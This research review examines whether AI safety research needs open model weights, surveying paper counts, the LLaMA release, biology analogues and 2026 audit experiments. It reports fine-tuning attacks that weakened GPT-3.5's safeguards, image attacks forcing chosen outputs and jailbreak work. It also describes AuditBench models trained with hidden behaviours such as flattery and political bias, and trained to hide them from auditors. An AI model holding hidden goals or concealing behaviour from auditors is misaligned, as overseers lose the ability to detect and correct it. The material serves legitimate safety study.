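They chose eight families of open-weight models: OpenAI's GPT-2, Meta's Llama-2 and Llama-3, Alibaba's Qwen and Qwen-1.5, Microsoft's Phi-3, Mistral, and Falcon, from the United Arab Emirates. For each family, they took up to 100 of the most-cited papers that named it in the title or abstract. They dropped papers that only mentioned the model or only prompted it, since neither requires the weights. They counted a use only if they could quote a passage that clearly described it.

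Of the 557 papers they reviewed, published between 2019 and 2024, 258 needed the weights. (A few papers appear under more than one family. Counting each paper once, the figures are 516 and 242.) The team then reviewed 195 papers that named GPT-4 or Claude 3, both closed models, and found that 129 had used at least one of the two.

### Seven uses and one

The 258 papers used the weights in seven ways:

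| Use | Share of papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | Training models on chemistry data until one beat GPT-4 at many chemistry tasks |
| Examination of internals | 27% | Working out how a network's layers build up a prediction |
| Compression | 27% | Shrinking a Mistral model from 12 billion parameters to 8 billion |
| Other modification | 16% | Giving GPT-2 a faster way to process long texts |
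| Continued pretraining (further training on a large, general body of text) | 8% | Training Llama-2 on medical articles and guidelines |
| Combination of models | 8% | Joining an image model to a language model to draft chest x-ray reports |
| Hardware benchmarking | 1% | Running a compressed Llama-3 on a laptop and a phone |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers did several of these things.

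All 129 papers on closed models used prompting, and none used fine-tuning. Researchers can use prompting to test a model's abilities and safety, label data, write training examples for other models and grade those models' answers. Because OpenAI sold a fine-tuning service, Miller and colleagues searched separately for papers that had used it. They found eight, all of which fine-tuned GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, bringing the total for closed models to 137.

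In one of those eight papers, a team that trained GPT-3.5 to do better on the bar exam wrote that its ability to interpret the training settings "is limited by OpenAI documentation and API functionality". As of June 2025, users of the service could upload at most 512 megabytes of data unless they asked for more, choose among three training methods and adjust a handful of settings. They could see a few measures of progress but not what had changed inside the model.

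This affects the largest number in the table. Miller and colleagues counted fine-tuning as needing weights only when they thought OpenAI's service could not have done the same job. For some papers they could not tell, because the researchers had not stated how much data they used. While the team was working, OpenAI also halved the service's data limit and added direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The team still counted that method as needing weights, which was reasonable because the service had not offered it when the researchers wrote their papers.

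Whether a study needs weights depends partly on what access developers sell at the time. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service, so some work that an API could have supported in 2025 may soon need weights again.

### A wider range, not a larger volume

Miller and colleagues concluded that open models support a more diverse range of uses than closed ones. That is surely right, but their method made any other conclusion hard to reach. They kept papers on open models only if the work needed weights, but kept papers on closed models if the researchers had used the model at all. If a team put the same questions to Llama-2 and GPT-4 and named both in its abstract, the paper would be left out of the Llama-2 sample and counted in the GPT-4 sample as an example of prompting.

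For the same reason, the counts of 258 and 137 are not evidence that open models produce nearly twice as much research. The team reviewed almost three times as many papers on open models, and it stopped at about 200 on closed ones because it kept finding the same use. That design is sensible for the team's goal of listing uses.

The figures give a rough estimate of how often people who work with open-weight models need the weights. The 258 papers are 46% of those reviewed, and the share must be higher among papers that used the model, because some of the other 299 never did. This is roughly consistent with Trišović and colleagues' estimate that scientists customised the model in 40% of their uses of open-weight models.

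The estimate is probably too high for research in general. A team that builds something on Llama-2 will usually say so in the abstract, while a team that uses it to label data may not mention it until the methods section. Miller and colleagues saw no reason to think that papers missing from their sample use open models differently, but this difference in reporting seems like a fairly good reason to think they do.

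The two studies disagree more on closed models. Trišović and colleagues found customisation in 18% of uses, but none of the 129 papers here involved it. The choice of models may explain part of this, since GPT-4 and Claude 3 were the newest and most restricted models of their time, and all eight fine-tuning papers used older ones.

Choosing papers by citations may also make safety work scarcer in this sample than in the literature as a whole. GPT-2 alone had 1,163 papers with at least two citations, and the team read the 100 most cited. Researchers tend to cite techniques they can reuse. The faster way of processing text in the table has more than 2,000 citations, and at least seven other papers in the sample used it. A careful study of one model's flaws would rarely attract that many citations.

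The choice of models could have a similar effect. Miller and colleagues picked model families for their popularity and performance, which left out models such as OLMo that come with their training data. They acknowledge that such models are valuable for some research, including studies of how training data leads to biases and risks.

### Methods and aims

In this study, a "use" is what researchers did to a model, whatever their purpose. Fine-tuning is the same use whether it teaches a model chemistry or makes it forget how to do something dangerous. Most of the examples in the table above were attempts to make models more capable or cheaper to run.

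Safety research appears in both halves of the study. Among the papers that needed weights, some researchers edited models to suppress toxic language, and others used a model's internals to design attacks on it. One such attack altered images to make a model that could read them produce an output the attackers had chosen, and it succeeded more than 80% of the time. Among the papers that only prompted closed models, researchers tested for bias, jailbreaks, made-up answers and unjustified confidence. Miller and colleagues did not report how many papers in each half had a safety aim. They have published their annotations, so someone could sort the papers by aim, but the result would describe only this sample.

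Some papers would also be hard to sort by aim. Researchers at the University of Virginia and Princeton found a simpler way to train models to give the answers people prefer. This is alignment research in the sense that it makes a model behave more as people want, but it also produced what its creators called the strongest model of its size. One person could reasonably count it as safety work and another as product improvement.

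Not all of this research is external either. Half of the papers on open models had an author at a company, and 87% had one at a university or other educational institution. The company authors include people at Meta who extended the length of text that Llama-2 can handle, which Meta could have done without releasing the weights.

### What access safety research needs

Some safety research requires access to a model's internals. Researchers in Singapore wanted to make Llama-2 and Mistral models harder to jailbreak. They examined the models' layers, the successive stages through which a network processes its input, and identified several that were critical for safety. After they edited those layers, the models resisted jailbreaks and still responded well to harmless requests. With only an API, the researchers could have measured how often jailbreaks worked, but they could not have found or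 edited those layers.

For other safety research, prompting is enough. One team assembled 346 images and 1,129 questions to test when models that read images misdescribe what they see. It tested 15 models, including GPT-4V and Claude 3, and found that simple changes such as flipping an image or editing its colours easily misled them. The team needed only the models' answers, and testing only models with public weights would have left out some of the ones people were most likely to be using.

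Some work falls in between, such as a study in which another team trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's service, on a handful of examples designed to undermine its safeguards. The model became less likely to refuse harmful requests. Training on more than 50,000 harmless examples also weakened the safeguards. The team ran the experiment on Llama-2 as well, but the GPT-3.5 result was arguably more important because OpenAI was selling access to that model.

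Interpretability does not always require weights either. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) surveys nearly 70 works that use interpretation to deal with false answers, harmful output, bias or leaks of private data. Some of the methods involve changing words in a prompt and observing how the answer changes, or asking a model to explain itself. Others, such as tracing a behaviour to the training examples that caused it, need the training data as well as the weights.

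The main kinds of safety research therefore need quite different things:

| Question | Method | Least access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does a model give false, biased or harmful answers? | Put test questions to it | Public API |
| Does further training weaken its safeguards? | Train it on new examples and test it again | Fine-tuning API |
| Which parts of the network are involved in a refusal? | Examine layers and change them | White-box access |
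| Which training examples led to a behaviour? | Estimate each example's influence | White-box access and the training data |
| What happens when people use the product? | Study records of real use | Data from the company that runs it |

The last row comes from Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that outsiders most lack information about AI products in everyday use. Weights contain no record of what users asked, what went wrong or how the company responded, so someone studying whether a chatbot makes lonely people more dependent on it would learn little from them.

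The table lists the least access each method requires, but researchers often have a choice of methods. One team in the CSET sample used prompts alone to estimate how confident closed models were in their answers. Its method did not perform significantly worse than methods that look inside a model, although the team said more access would have helped. A study that examines a model's internals may therefore not have needed to.

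The main argument for studying a model's internals is that it might behave well during testing and differently afterwards, and no list of test questions can rule this out. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for safety, say that standard behavioural safety measures are not robust to such deception. They also say it is unclear whether current methods for studying internals can deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss. Access to weights is therefore essential for this research, but the research may not yet work on the problems where it is most needed.

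Silva's 38% is still the best available figure for the share of safety research that examines model internals. If that share holds for 2025, nearly 500 of the year's 1,282 safety papers examined internals. The figure could understate how much safety research depends on weights, since a paper can train or edit a model without analysing its internals. It also depends on what counts as safety. Silva classed general work on reliability and explainable AI separately, so that ordinary improvements in reliability would not inflate the safety total.

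### Which models interpretability papers study

Nobody seems to have published a sound count of safety papers by the model they studied. The two surveys that might contain one have no column for the model. The tables in Lee and colleagues' survey list each work's safety issue, methods and where it was published. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical interpretability methods, labels each paper in its safety and reliability group by the part of the network involved and the methods used to find and change it.

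*The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) reviews research on how language models represent syntax, a narrow subject outside safety, and counts the results for each model. Google's BERT, released in 2018, accounts for 30% of the results in its database, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. Four models (BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and a multilingual BERT) account for 62%. The review attributes BERT's dominance to its early availability, its strong performance at the time and its suitability for many research questions. Research is now spreading to more models.

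Safety researchers have more reason to study recent models, so their choices are probably less lopsided. But they too seem to concentrate on a few small ones. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, uses four models that its creators chose partly because the field already studies them:

| Model | Developer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | Meta | 8 billion |
| Gemma-2 2B | Google | 2 billion |
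| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Alibaba | 0.5 billion |
| GPT-2 Small | OpenAI | 0.117 billion |

All four have open weights. GPT-2 Small dates from 2019 and is about 70 times smaller than the Llama model. According to *MIB*, researchers have studied GPT-2 Small extensively, but it may work in qualitatively different ways from larger models.

*Modelpedia* (2026) catalogues findings about AI models from papers at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2024 and 2025. Almost none of its findings about closed models rest on an intervention, in which researchers change something and observe the effect, while the share varies widely among open-weight models. This is what one would expect if outsiders cannot access the internals of closed models, and it matches the CSET result, which came from a different method and set of papers. But the catalogue covers all kinds of findings, not only those about safety,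 and about 45% of the 2025 papers yielded no clear finding.

Researchers can study only the models available to them. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) notes that most of these models reflect research or commercial interests, so they are not a representative sample of the models that could exist. It recommends model families such as Pythia and OLMo 2, which research groups built for study. For studying how a dangerous tendency develops during training, a modest model with many saved checkpoints may be more useful than a much stronger one released only in its final form.

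### Who writes safety papers

How much safety research is external depends on who the authors work for. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The authors worked at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. A keyword search followed by a check with a language model left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability:

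| | Six universities | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability papers | 795 | 383 |
| The same, adjusted for authorship | 438 | 255 |
| Share of generative AI papers, adjusted | 12% | 16% |

The adjustment divides each paper among its authors' employers. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half a paper. The adjustment raises the companies' share of the safety papers from 33% to 37%.

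Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for their safety papers than any of the six universities. Citations are a poor measure of quality, and a famous company's papers probably get more of them for the same work. Still, the gap is a reason not to judge outsiders' contribution by the number of papers alone.

These numbers don't show how much research developers did on their own closed models, because Strauss and colleagues did not record which model each paper studied. A Google DeepMind paper might be about Gemini (closed), Gemma (open) or another company's model. Their definition of safety and reliability is also broad. It covers privacy, fairness and performance benchmarks as well as alignment, and interpretability is only one of eight categories.

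The sample leaves out system cards (the reports that companies publish about testing a new model) and cannot include companies' unpublished research. Both would add to the developers' share. It also leaves out every other university, all Chinese institutions, and the nonprofits and government institutes that test AI models, which would add to the outsiders' share.

Developers do some interpretability research that nobody else could. Two of the nearly 70 works in Lee and colleagues' survey are 2025 studies that Anthropic published itself, in which its researchers traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's closed models. We can't use that fraction to estimate developers' share of the research, because the survey selected representative works, mostly from academic venues.

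A crude calculation suggests that outsiders with downloaded weights do most of the published safety research on model internals. Nearly 500 such papers appeared in 2025. If companies wrote a third of them, as in Strauss and colleagues' sample, outsiders wrote more than 300. Few people outside the companies have private white-box access, so nearly all of those 300 must have used open weights. The total number of papers using open weights could be a good deal higher, because company researchers also work on open models. The sample may also overstate the companies' share, since it covers the leading AI companies but only six universities.

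This calculation is weak evidence because it mixes two samples that define safety differently. But the conclusion would hold even with fairly large errors in either number. It leaves open how many separate releases this research required, since most of these papers could perhaps have used any of a few small models.

### What a sound count would need

A better count is feasible, because different teams have already built most of the parts. It would need the following:

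- A defined set of safety papers. Silva has shown that sorting tens of thousands of papers by topic is practical, and CSET publishes metadata on research papers that include the predictions of an AI safety classifier. The set should also include preprints and companies' own reports, since conference papers miss much of the work on closed models.
- The role of each model in each paper, such as the subject of the study or a grader of answers. Dong and colleagues have proposed a checklist on which authors would state this. None of the four existing checklists they compared it with fully covers the point.
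- The kind of access the researchers used, and whether a lesser kind would have served. The proposed checklist asks whether they ran the model from local weights or through somebody's service, which would settle the first part. The second takes judgement, as Miller and colleagues found with fine-tuning.
- The authors' employers, matched to the developer of the model under study. A Meta researcher's paper on Llama is internal work, while the same person's paper on Qwen is external.
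- A check by hand that looks for models and papers the automated steps missed, as well as for mistakes in what they found.

Computing costs should not be an obstacle. Dong and colleagues extracted the models, authors and affiliations from 74,029 papers in about 90 hours on a single high-end chip, including failed runs. The main expense would be paying people who understand safety research to read a few hundred papers and decide what each was for.

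## Studies of what happened after models and research materials were opened

Even a sound count of safety papers would not show how many would have been written without the release of a model's weights. In *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), Mahyar Habibi, an economist at Bocconi University, tried to measure the effect of a release on language-model research in general. Habibi examined how researchers' activity changed after Meta released its first LLaMA model on February 24, 2023. Economists have found clearer evidence in biology, where existing research materials became much easier to get.

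### The LLaMA release

Papers and patents appear too slowly to show the effect of an event in a particular week, so Habibi counted contributions on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. Most contributions are changes to code, but GitHub also counts code reviews, problem reports and proposed changes.

The study covers 21 weeks and compares about 6,400 people who had worked on the code for papers about language models with about 4,800 people who had worked on 20 popular projects outside AI, such as the programming language Go and the game engine Godot. Habibi excluded Meta's employees and any researcher who made no contributions in the weeks before the release.

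In its simplest form, the regression is:

y(i,t) = α(i) + τ(t) + β × Treated(i,t) + ε(i,t)

- y(i,t) is the change in person i's contributions in week t, relative to that person's weekly average before the release. For someone who goes from four contributions a week to ten, y is 1.5.
- α(i) is a constant for each person, which absorbs lasting differences between people.
- τ(t) is a constant for each week, which absorbs anything that affects both groups equally, such as a public holiday.
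- Treated(i,t) is 1 for a language-model researcher after the release and 0 in all other cases.
- β is the extra change among researchers, beyond the change in the comparison group.
- ε(i,t) is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

If researchers' contributions rose by 150% on average and everyone else's rose by 30%, β would be 1.2. Habibi's main estimate was 1.202, or a rise of about 120%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 82% to 159%. Other versions of the analysis gave different results:

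| Method | All researchers | Academia | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 120% | 135% | 89% |
| Separate straight-line trend for each group | 134% | 145% | 113% |
| Comparison group reweighted to match earlier trends | 111% | 125% | 77% |
| Only the days before GPT-4's release | 34% | 31% | 40% |
| The same days, with separate trends | 62% | 59% | 75% |

Habibi summarises the effect as a rise of 40% to 140%, although the lowest estimate is 34%. The difference between academia and industry in the main comparison could be due to chance.

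### How much of the rise was due to LLaMA?

Habibi acknowledged that causal claims about such a busy period are difficult to make. Researchers' activity was already rising relative to the comparison group before the release. The estimates in the second and third rows of the table account for this and remain above 100%, so the earlier trend is unlikely to explain the result if it continued steadily. But it may not have been steady, because ChatGPT had come out less than three months before LLaMA and interest in language models was growing quickly.

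OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, only 18 days after LLaMA. To check whether GPT-4 affected the results, Habibi repeated the analysis with daily data ending on March 13, and also found no jump in activity when GPT-4 appeared. This suggests that GPT-4 doesn't explain the results, but the shorter analysis covers only about 11 days after LLaMA's release. Habibi left out the first week, when researchers' contributions fell sharply, perhaps because they were trying out LLaMA.

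Even the shorter period includes March 1, when OpenAI began selling API access to the model behind ChatGPT. So some of the extra activity could have come from people building on a closed model.

The comparison group also has a different calendar, since contributors to Go or Godot don't work towards AI conference deadlines. Two major conferences had deadlines in late January, before the release, and another had one in mid-May. Habibi argued that these dates don't fit the steep rise after LLaMA and the levelling off several weeks later. This argument is reasonable, but repeating the comparison for early 2022 would be a better test because it would show whether researchers' activity usually rises in the spring.

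A more serious problem is how Habibi selected the researcher group. Habibi collected the list of papers in January 2024 and describes no rule that limits the group to people who had worked on a language-model paper before LLaMA's release. Someone who wrote little code until joining a language-model project in April 2023 could therefore be in the group because of that project, and their work on it would count as a rise in activity. This could produce a positive estimate even if LLaMA had no effect. Habibi's two alternative ways of identifying researchers also relied on their papers, so neither clearly solves the problem. Selecting researchers only from papers published before the release would solve it.

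The size of the estimate also depends heavily on averaging percentages. Suppose one researcher goes from 0.1 contributions a week to 1, and another goes from 20 to 22. Their average increase is 455%, but their combined contributions rise by only 14%. Habibi chose percentages so that the most active people wouldn't dominate the result, but that choice gives great weight to people who had contributed very little.

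Habibi also analysed the raw number of contributions. One method gave a rise of 0.78 contributions per person per week. Another gave 1.133, with no unit stated. If this is a ratio, as seems likely, total contributions rose by about 13%. Under the other common reading, they rose by about 210%. Combined with the first result, that would imply that researchers had previously been making less than one contribution every two weeks. The raw counts support Habibi's conclusion that activity rose, but probably not the idea that the total amount of work more than doubled.

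### What GitHub activity leaves out

Contributions are a rough measure of research. A programmer can record the same work as one large change or ten small ones, and an important interpretability result may need little new code. Habibi used them only as a stand-in for research activity and did not aim to measure LLaMA's effect precisely.

The results for public code also matter because outsiders can build only on work they can see. Habibi found that academics made significantly more changes to public code after the release, but found no significant change among industry researchers.

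The study doesn't measure the quality of research or separate safety research from other work, such as making LLaMA run faster on a laptop. It also has no data on which researchers used LLaMA. Habibi linked people to papers, so someone could extend the study by sorting those papers into safety and other topics and checking which ones used the model.

Meta first offered LLaMA's weights to researchers under a non-commercial licence, and the weights leaked online about a week later. Habibi therefore measured activity after a mix of controlled research access and unauthorised public access, rather than after a purely public release. Meta did not allow commercial use until it released LLaMA-2 in July 2023.

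The comparison also can't separate the effect of open weights from the effect of a better model. If Meta had offered LLaMA only through an API, researchers might still have started new projects with it. The study is reasonable evidence that language-model researchers became more active around the time of the release, but weak evidence of how much of that increase came from access to weights.

### A count of sixty safety studies

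Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose in *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* that any company releasing a leading model should also have to publish a smaller one, with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters. The company would train the small model on the same data and teach it to imitate the large one. Outsiders could then do safety research on the small model while the company kept the large one private. The team estimates that the small model would cost less than $100,000 to produce.

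The team calls LLaMA a natural experiment in this approach and says that more than 60 peer-reviewed studies used models derived from it for safety research. The team gives no source for this number and doesn't explain how it found the studies.

More importantly, there is no comparison group, and the number of safety papers was growing quickly anyway. Sixty studies over more than two years would also be a small part of the field, since Silva counted 1,282 safety papers in 2025 alone. However, the true number of safety studies that used LLaMA may well be much higher.

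Two of the examples also may not count as external safety research. Meta itself developed Llama Guard, which checks the inputs and outputs of language models, and LLAMAFUZZ uses a language model to look for bugs in ordinary software. LLaMA was also not an analog model in the proposed sense, because Meta did not make it as a small copy of a larger private model. The list shows that people used LLaMA for safety research, but not how much safety research its release added.

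### Easier access to engineered mice

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) studied a change that came closer to a real experiment. In the 1990s, scientists used several methods to alter the genes of laboratory mice. The chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two of these methods, Cre-lox and Onco. Researchers who wanted to use the mice were supposed to sign a licence that required annual progress reports, limited how they shared mice with colleagues, and gave DuPont a share of the revenue from any commercial product.

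In 1998 and 1999, the US National Institutes of Health negotiated agreements with DuPont that removed most of these conditions for academics. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), researchers then only had to fill out a one-page form and pay a small fee. The agreements didn't affect mice made by a third method, called knock-out, or mice with natural mutations, which were already easy to get.

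Scientists who create a new kind of mouse publish a paper about it, and others normally cite that paper when they use the mouse. Murray and colleagues therefore tracked the use of 2,171 kinds of mice by counting citations through 2006. They compared the 130 kinds covered by the agreements with the other 2,041, adjusting for each paper's age, the calendar year and lasting differences between papers.

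Once new work had had two years to reach publication, citations to the newly accessible mice were about 30% higher than they would otherwise have been. The increase was 22% over the next three years and 43% after that. This growth suggests that scientists had not just postponed projects until the rules changed, which should have produced an early burst followed by a decline. Citations did not rise significantly before the agreements, although the year-by-year estimates were imprecise.

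The increase was larger for citations in 50 leading journals, at 41%. This is a limited measure of quality, but it suggests that the additional work was not mostly minor.

Murray and colleagues also examined who did the new work and how varied it was. They classified the people and subjects in each citing paper by whether they had appeared in earlier papers about the same mouse:

| What they counted | New to that mouse | Already linked to it |
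|---|---|---|
| Senior authors | +38% | +13% |
| Institutions | +27% | +13% |
| Subject keywords | +26% | −8% |
| Journals | +38% | +20% |

All four increases in the middle column were statistically significant, but in the last column only the change for journals was clearly significant. The agreements therefore seem to have brought in new people and research directions, which is an important part of the many-eyes argument.

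However, an experienced scientist who switched from one mouse to another would count as "new," so the result doesn't show that more people entered biology. Some research on the newly accessible mice may also have replaced research on mice in the comparison group, in which case the comparison could overstate the growth in total research.

Before the agreements, Cre-lox mice were also much harder to get than Onco mice. Scientists could already get many Onco mice from a non-profit laboratory, although using them without a licence carried legal risk. Citations rose by 47% for Cre-lox mice and 27% for Onco mice. This would fit with openness mattering most where existing access is poor, but with only 28 kinds of Cre-lox mice, the difference could be due to chance.

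The final version of the study, which Murray and colleagues published in 2016, found no reduction in the creation of new mice. Easier access might have caused one, since scientists had less control over how others used the mice they created.

### Genes that one company held for two years

Heidi Williams studied the opposite change, a temporary restriction. Around 2000, the publicly funded Human Genome Project and the company Celera were both sequencing human DNA. The public project put its results online within a day. Celera published a draft in 2001 but restricted use of its data until the public project had sequenced the same genes, which it did by 2003.

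Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared 1,682 genes that Celera had sequenced first with other human genes. She counted later publications on how each gene affects health and other traits, and recorded whether anyone offered a diagnostic test based on the gene.

Among genes sequenced in 2001, Celera's had an average of 1.2 publications by 2009, compared with 2.1 for the others. Companies or laboratories had developed tests based on 3.0% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others. These comparisons could be misleading because the public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes early. Adjusting for earlier publications on each gene reduced the difference in later publications from 0.88 to 0.33 per gene. The remaining difference was about 15% of the average for all genes.

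Williams then followed the same genes over time and found that restrictions were associated with 0.11 fewer publications per gene per year, about 45% of the average. She also compared 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with 635 that became public in 2003. Scientists had shown about equal interest in the two groups beforehand. Annual publications on the two groups soon became similar again, but knowledge of what the genes did remained about a year behind for the genes Celera had held longer.

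Williams concluded from these comparisons that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%. Removing a restriction with that effect would increase the amount of work by 25% to 43%, close to the result for mice. Her estimates for individual outcomes vary more widely than the 20% to 30% range, but most are statistically significant and all the main ones show a reduction.

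Like the mouse study, this one can't rule out that scientists switched subjects. Williams acknowledged that they might have worked on other genes instead of doing less research overall. Her main results also don't separate newcomers from established researchers or academics from companies, so they don't show who did the additional work once the genes became public.

Celera formally allowed academics to use its data for non-commercial research and to publish the results. But one scientist told Williams that she was unsure whether the rules let her share the data with her own graduate students. Academics who hoped their work might have commercial uses also had reason to worry. An AI company that offers researchers private access under a complicated contract could discourage them in the same way, even if it rejects very few applications.

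### Collections that store and share materials

Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern studied biological resource centres, which make existing discoveries easier to use. These centres, which MIT News describes as "living libraries", store materials such as cells and microbes, check that they are correctly labelled, and supply them to other scientists. In a 2007 presentation, *A Penny for your Quotes?*, Furman and Stern argued that producing knowledge doesn't guarantee that other people can use it.

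Important materials are more likely to end up in these centres, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the centres' benefit. Furman and Stern therefore used cases in which outside events moved materials between institutions. Their difference-in-differences analysis, described in the abstract of *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants*, separates the effect of the centre from the importance of the original discovery. According to Murray and colleagues, Furman and Stern found a significant positive effect on later research.

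This suggests that, besides permission to use a research material, scientists need to be able to find it, get it cheaply and trust that it is genuine. That is a reason to put AI model weights on a reliable public site with clear documentation. A company could also provide some of these benefits without publishing weights, by keeping a fixed version of a closed model available to researchers for many years.

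### How far the biology carries over

The biological studies are better evidence about cause than the LLaMA study because the mice and genes existed before access to them changed, so economists could compare the same material under two sets of rules. Most open-weight models have no earlier period under different rules, because their developers publish the weights when they first release the model. A rise in research after release therefore combines the effect of a new model with the effect of access to its weights.

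The mouse agreements gave academics a cheap, standard and predictable way to get the mice, but didn't make them available to everyone without conditions. For AI, the closest equivalent might be a programme that gives any qualified researcher white-box access after a short application. The mouse results support such a programme at least as much as they support publishing weights. Celera's genes are a closer match to public weights, since they eventually entered the public domain.

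The cost of using these materials also differs. Anyone with a computer can read a gene sequence, and a laboratory that already works with mice can usually keep another kind. The largest open-weight models need expensive chips, so opening them probably brings in fewer newcomers than opening a small model would. However, people can copy weights instantly, while a laboratory has to breed and ship mice.

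Safety researchers also have more alternatives to a particular AI model than biologists had to a particular mouse. Making a new kind of mouse took at least 18 months, and a biologist studying a genetic disease needs the gene that causes it. Safety researchers can often use another open-weight model, so releasing one that resembles existing models will probably have a smaller effect.

Finally, people who want openness in biology usually hope for more research on a mouse, but more research on an AI model may have little to do with safety. Suppose a release increases all AI research by 30% in a field where 6.4% of papers are about safety, as in Silva's 2025 data. If the extra work has the same mix, there would be about 19 more papers on safety and 281 more on other subjects for every 1,000 existing papers. The safety share of the extra work could be higher, because many safety researchers need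 weights, or lower, because companies also use open-weight models to develop products. None of these studies measured this share.

With those reservations, the evidence from biology makes it plausible that easier access to a model's weights increases research by tens of percent, and that newcomers do a good part of the extra work. It gives less reason to expect research to double.

### Using later releases

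The effect of openness is hard to isolate. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) examines how long-term US government bond prices changed around the releases of AI models. It notes that open-weight models tend to be further behind the strongest models, and that Chinese companies are more likely than American ones to release weights. Differences in research after open and closed releases might therefore reflect a model's strength or its developer's nationality instead of its openness. In the bond study, no such alternative consistently explained the differences between open and closed releases, but the same may not be true of research.

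*Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) examines how scientists' funding is related to their use of open-weight models. It presents its estimates as associations because funding was not randomly assigned to papers. It also notes that researchers choose the size of the model they use. A scientist with more money can choose both a larger model and a more ambitious project, so a simple comparison could attribute the effects of the money to the model.

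A better study of AI safety could use several releases, such as Google's Gemma models, DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's gpt-oss. It would identify a group of safety researchers before each release, so that later activity couldn't affect who was included. It would compare research that needs weights, such as finding the parts of a network involved in refusals, with research that needs only prompts. If both kinds grew equally, general interest in AI would be the more likely explanation. If research that needs weights grew faster than prompt-only research after several releases, but not before them, that would be much stronger evidence than the LLaMA study provides.

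If a developer released the weights of a model it had previously offered only through an API, researchers could compare work on that model before and after the release, with similar models that stayed closed as the comparison group. This would match the mouse study even more closely.

Economists could also learn from restrictions on access. Once OpenAI has stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs, they could compare safety research that relied on those jobs with research that needs only prompts. They could also check whether researchers who relied on fine-tuning move to open-weight models, take up other questions or leave safety research. This check would address the possibility of substitution, which the studies of mice and genes left open.

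## Whether auditors with deeper access find more

None of the studies of releases measured how much access to the weights adds to what a single researcher finds. Several teams tested this in 2026 using AI systems as auditors, and the results are less favourable to white-box access than one might expect.

### The argument for white-box audits

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient, and they expected white-box auditors to benefit from gradient-guided attacks, fine-tuning and interpretability tools. Gradient-guided attacks are more efficient than guessing and can find failures that guesses would miss. If such an attack can't break a model's safeguards, that is better evidence of safety than a failed search by hand. Interpretability tools might expose biased reasoning in a system that passes a simple statistical test for discrimination.

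Casper and colleagues also pointed out that a developer who knows the test questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the flaw. They wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access as well, meaning the code, training data, documentation and results of the developer's own tests.

Auditors with the weights can still do everything that auditors without them can, but they may find less if they spend their limited time on a tool that doesn't help.

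### Models with planted behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight Meta model. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appeared in many conversations. Others appeared only in particular situations. For example, some versions favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers.

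The team planted each behaviour in two ways. Half of the models learned it from 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. The other models learned it from 40,000 invented documents reporting that testers had observed the behaviour in a fictional AI called PRISM-4. When the team then told one of these models that it was PRISM-4, it showed the behaviour.

Many of these models admitted to the behaviour when asked, which would have made the audits too easy. The team therefore trained them not to confess, again in two ways. The weaker training used examples of answers that kept the behaviour secret. The stronger training added examples of confessions, marked as answers to avoid.

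The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most audits it also had one of 12 extra tools. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The team ran 16 audits for every combination of model and tools, or 11,648 in total.

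### Success with and without the internals

The three best tools needed only the model's inputs and outputs. In text completion, the model continues a piece of plain text outside any conversation. In user sampling, it writes what a user might say next. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and the model finishes it. None of these helped when the auditor had to come up with the prompts itself. They helped a great deal when a second AI model wrote a varied batch of prompts, ran them all and passed on the results:

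| What the auditor had | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of the three tools, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Chat and user sampling, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Chat and text completion, with a helper | 58.0% |

The team also tried five white-box tools. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. A sparse autoencoder splits the activations into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. The logit lens converts activations from partway through the network into words. The other two were forms of steering, which adds a pattern to the activations to push the model towards honesty or towards confessing.

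The average effect of these five tools depended on how the team had trained the models:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Success with white-box tools, compared with chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Demonstrations | Weaker | Changed by less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | Down by 3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | Down by 3.8 points |

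The four groups are the same size, so the gains and losses nearly cancel out. But these averages include honesty steering, which often produced false confessions. The auditor followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3% across all models. In the first group, the other four tools averaged about 51%, 11 points above chat alone, while text completion with a helper reached 86.6% on the same models.

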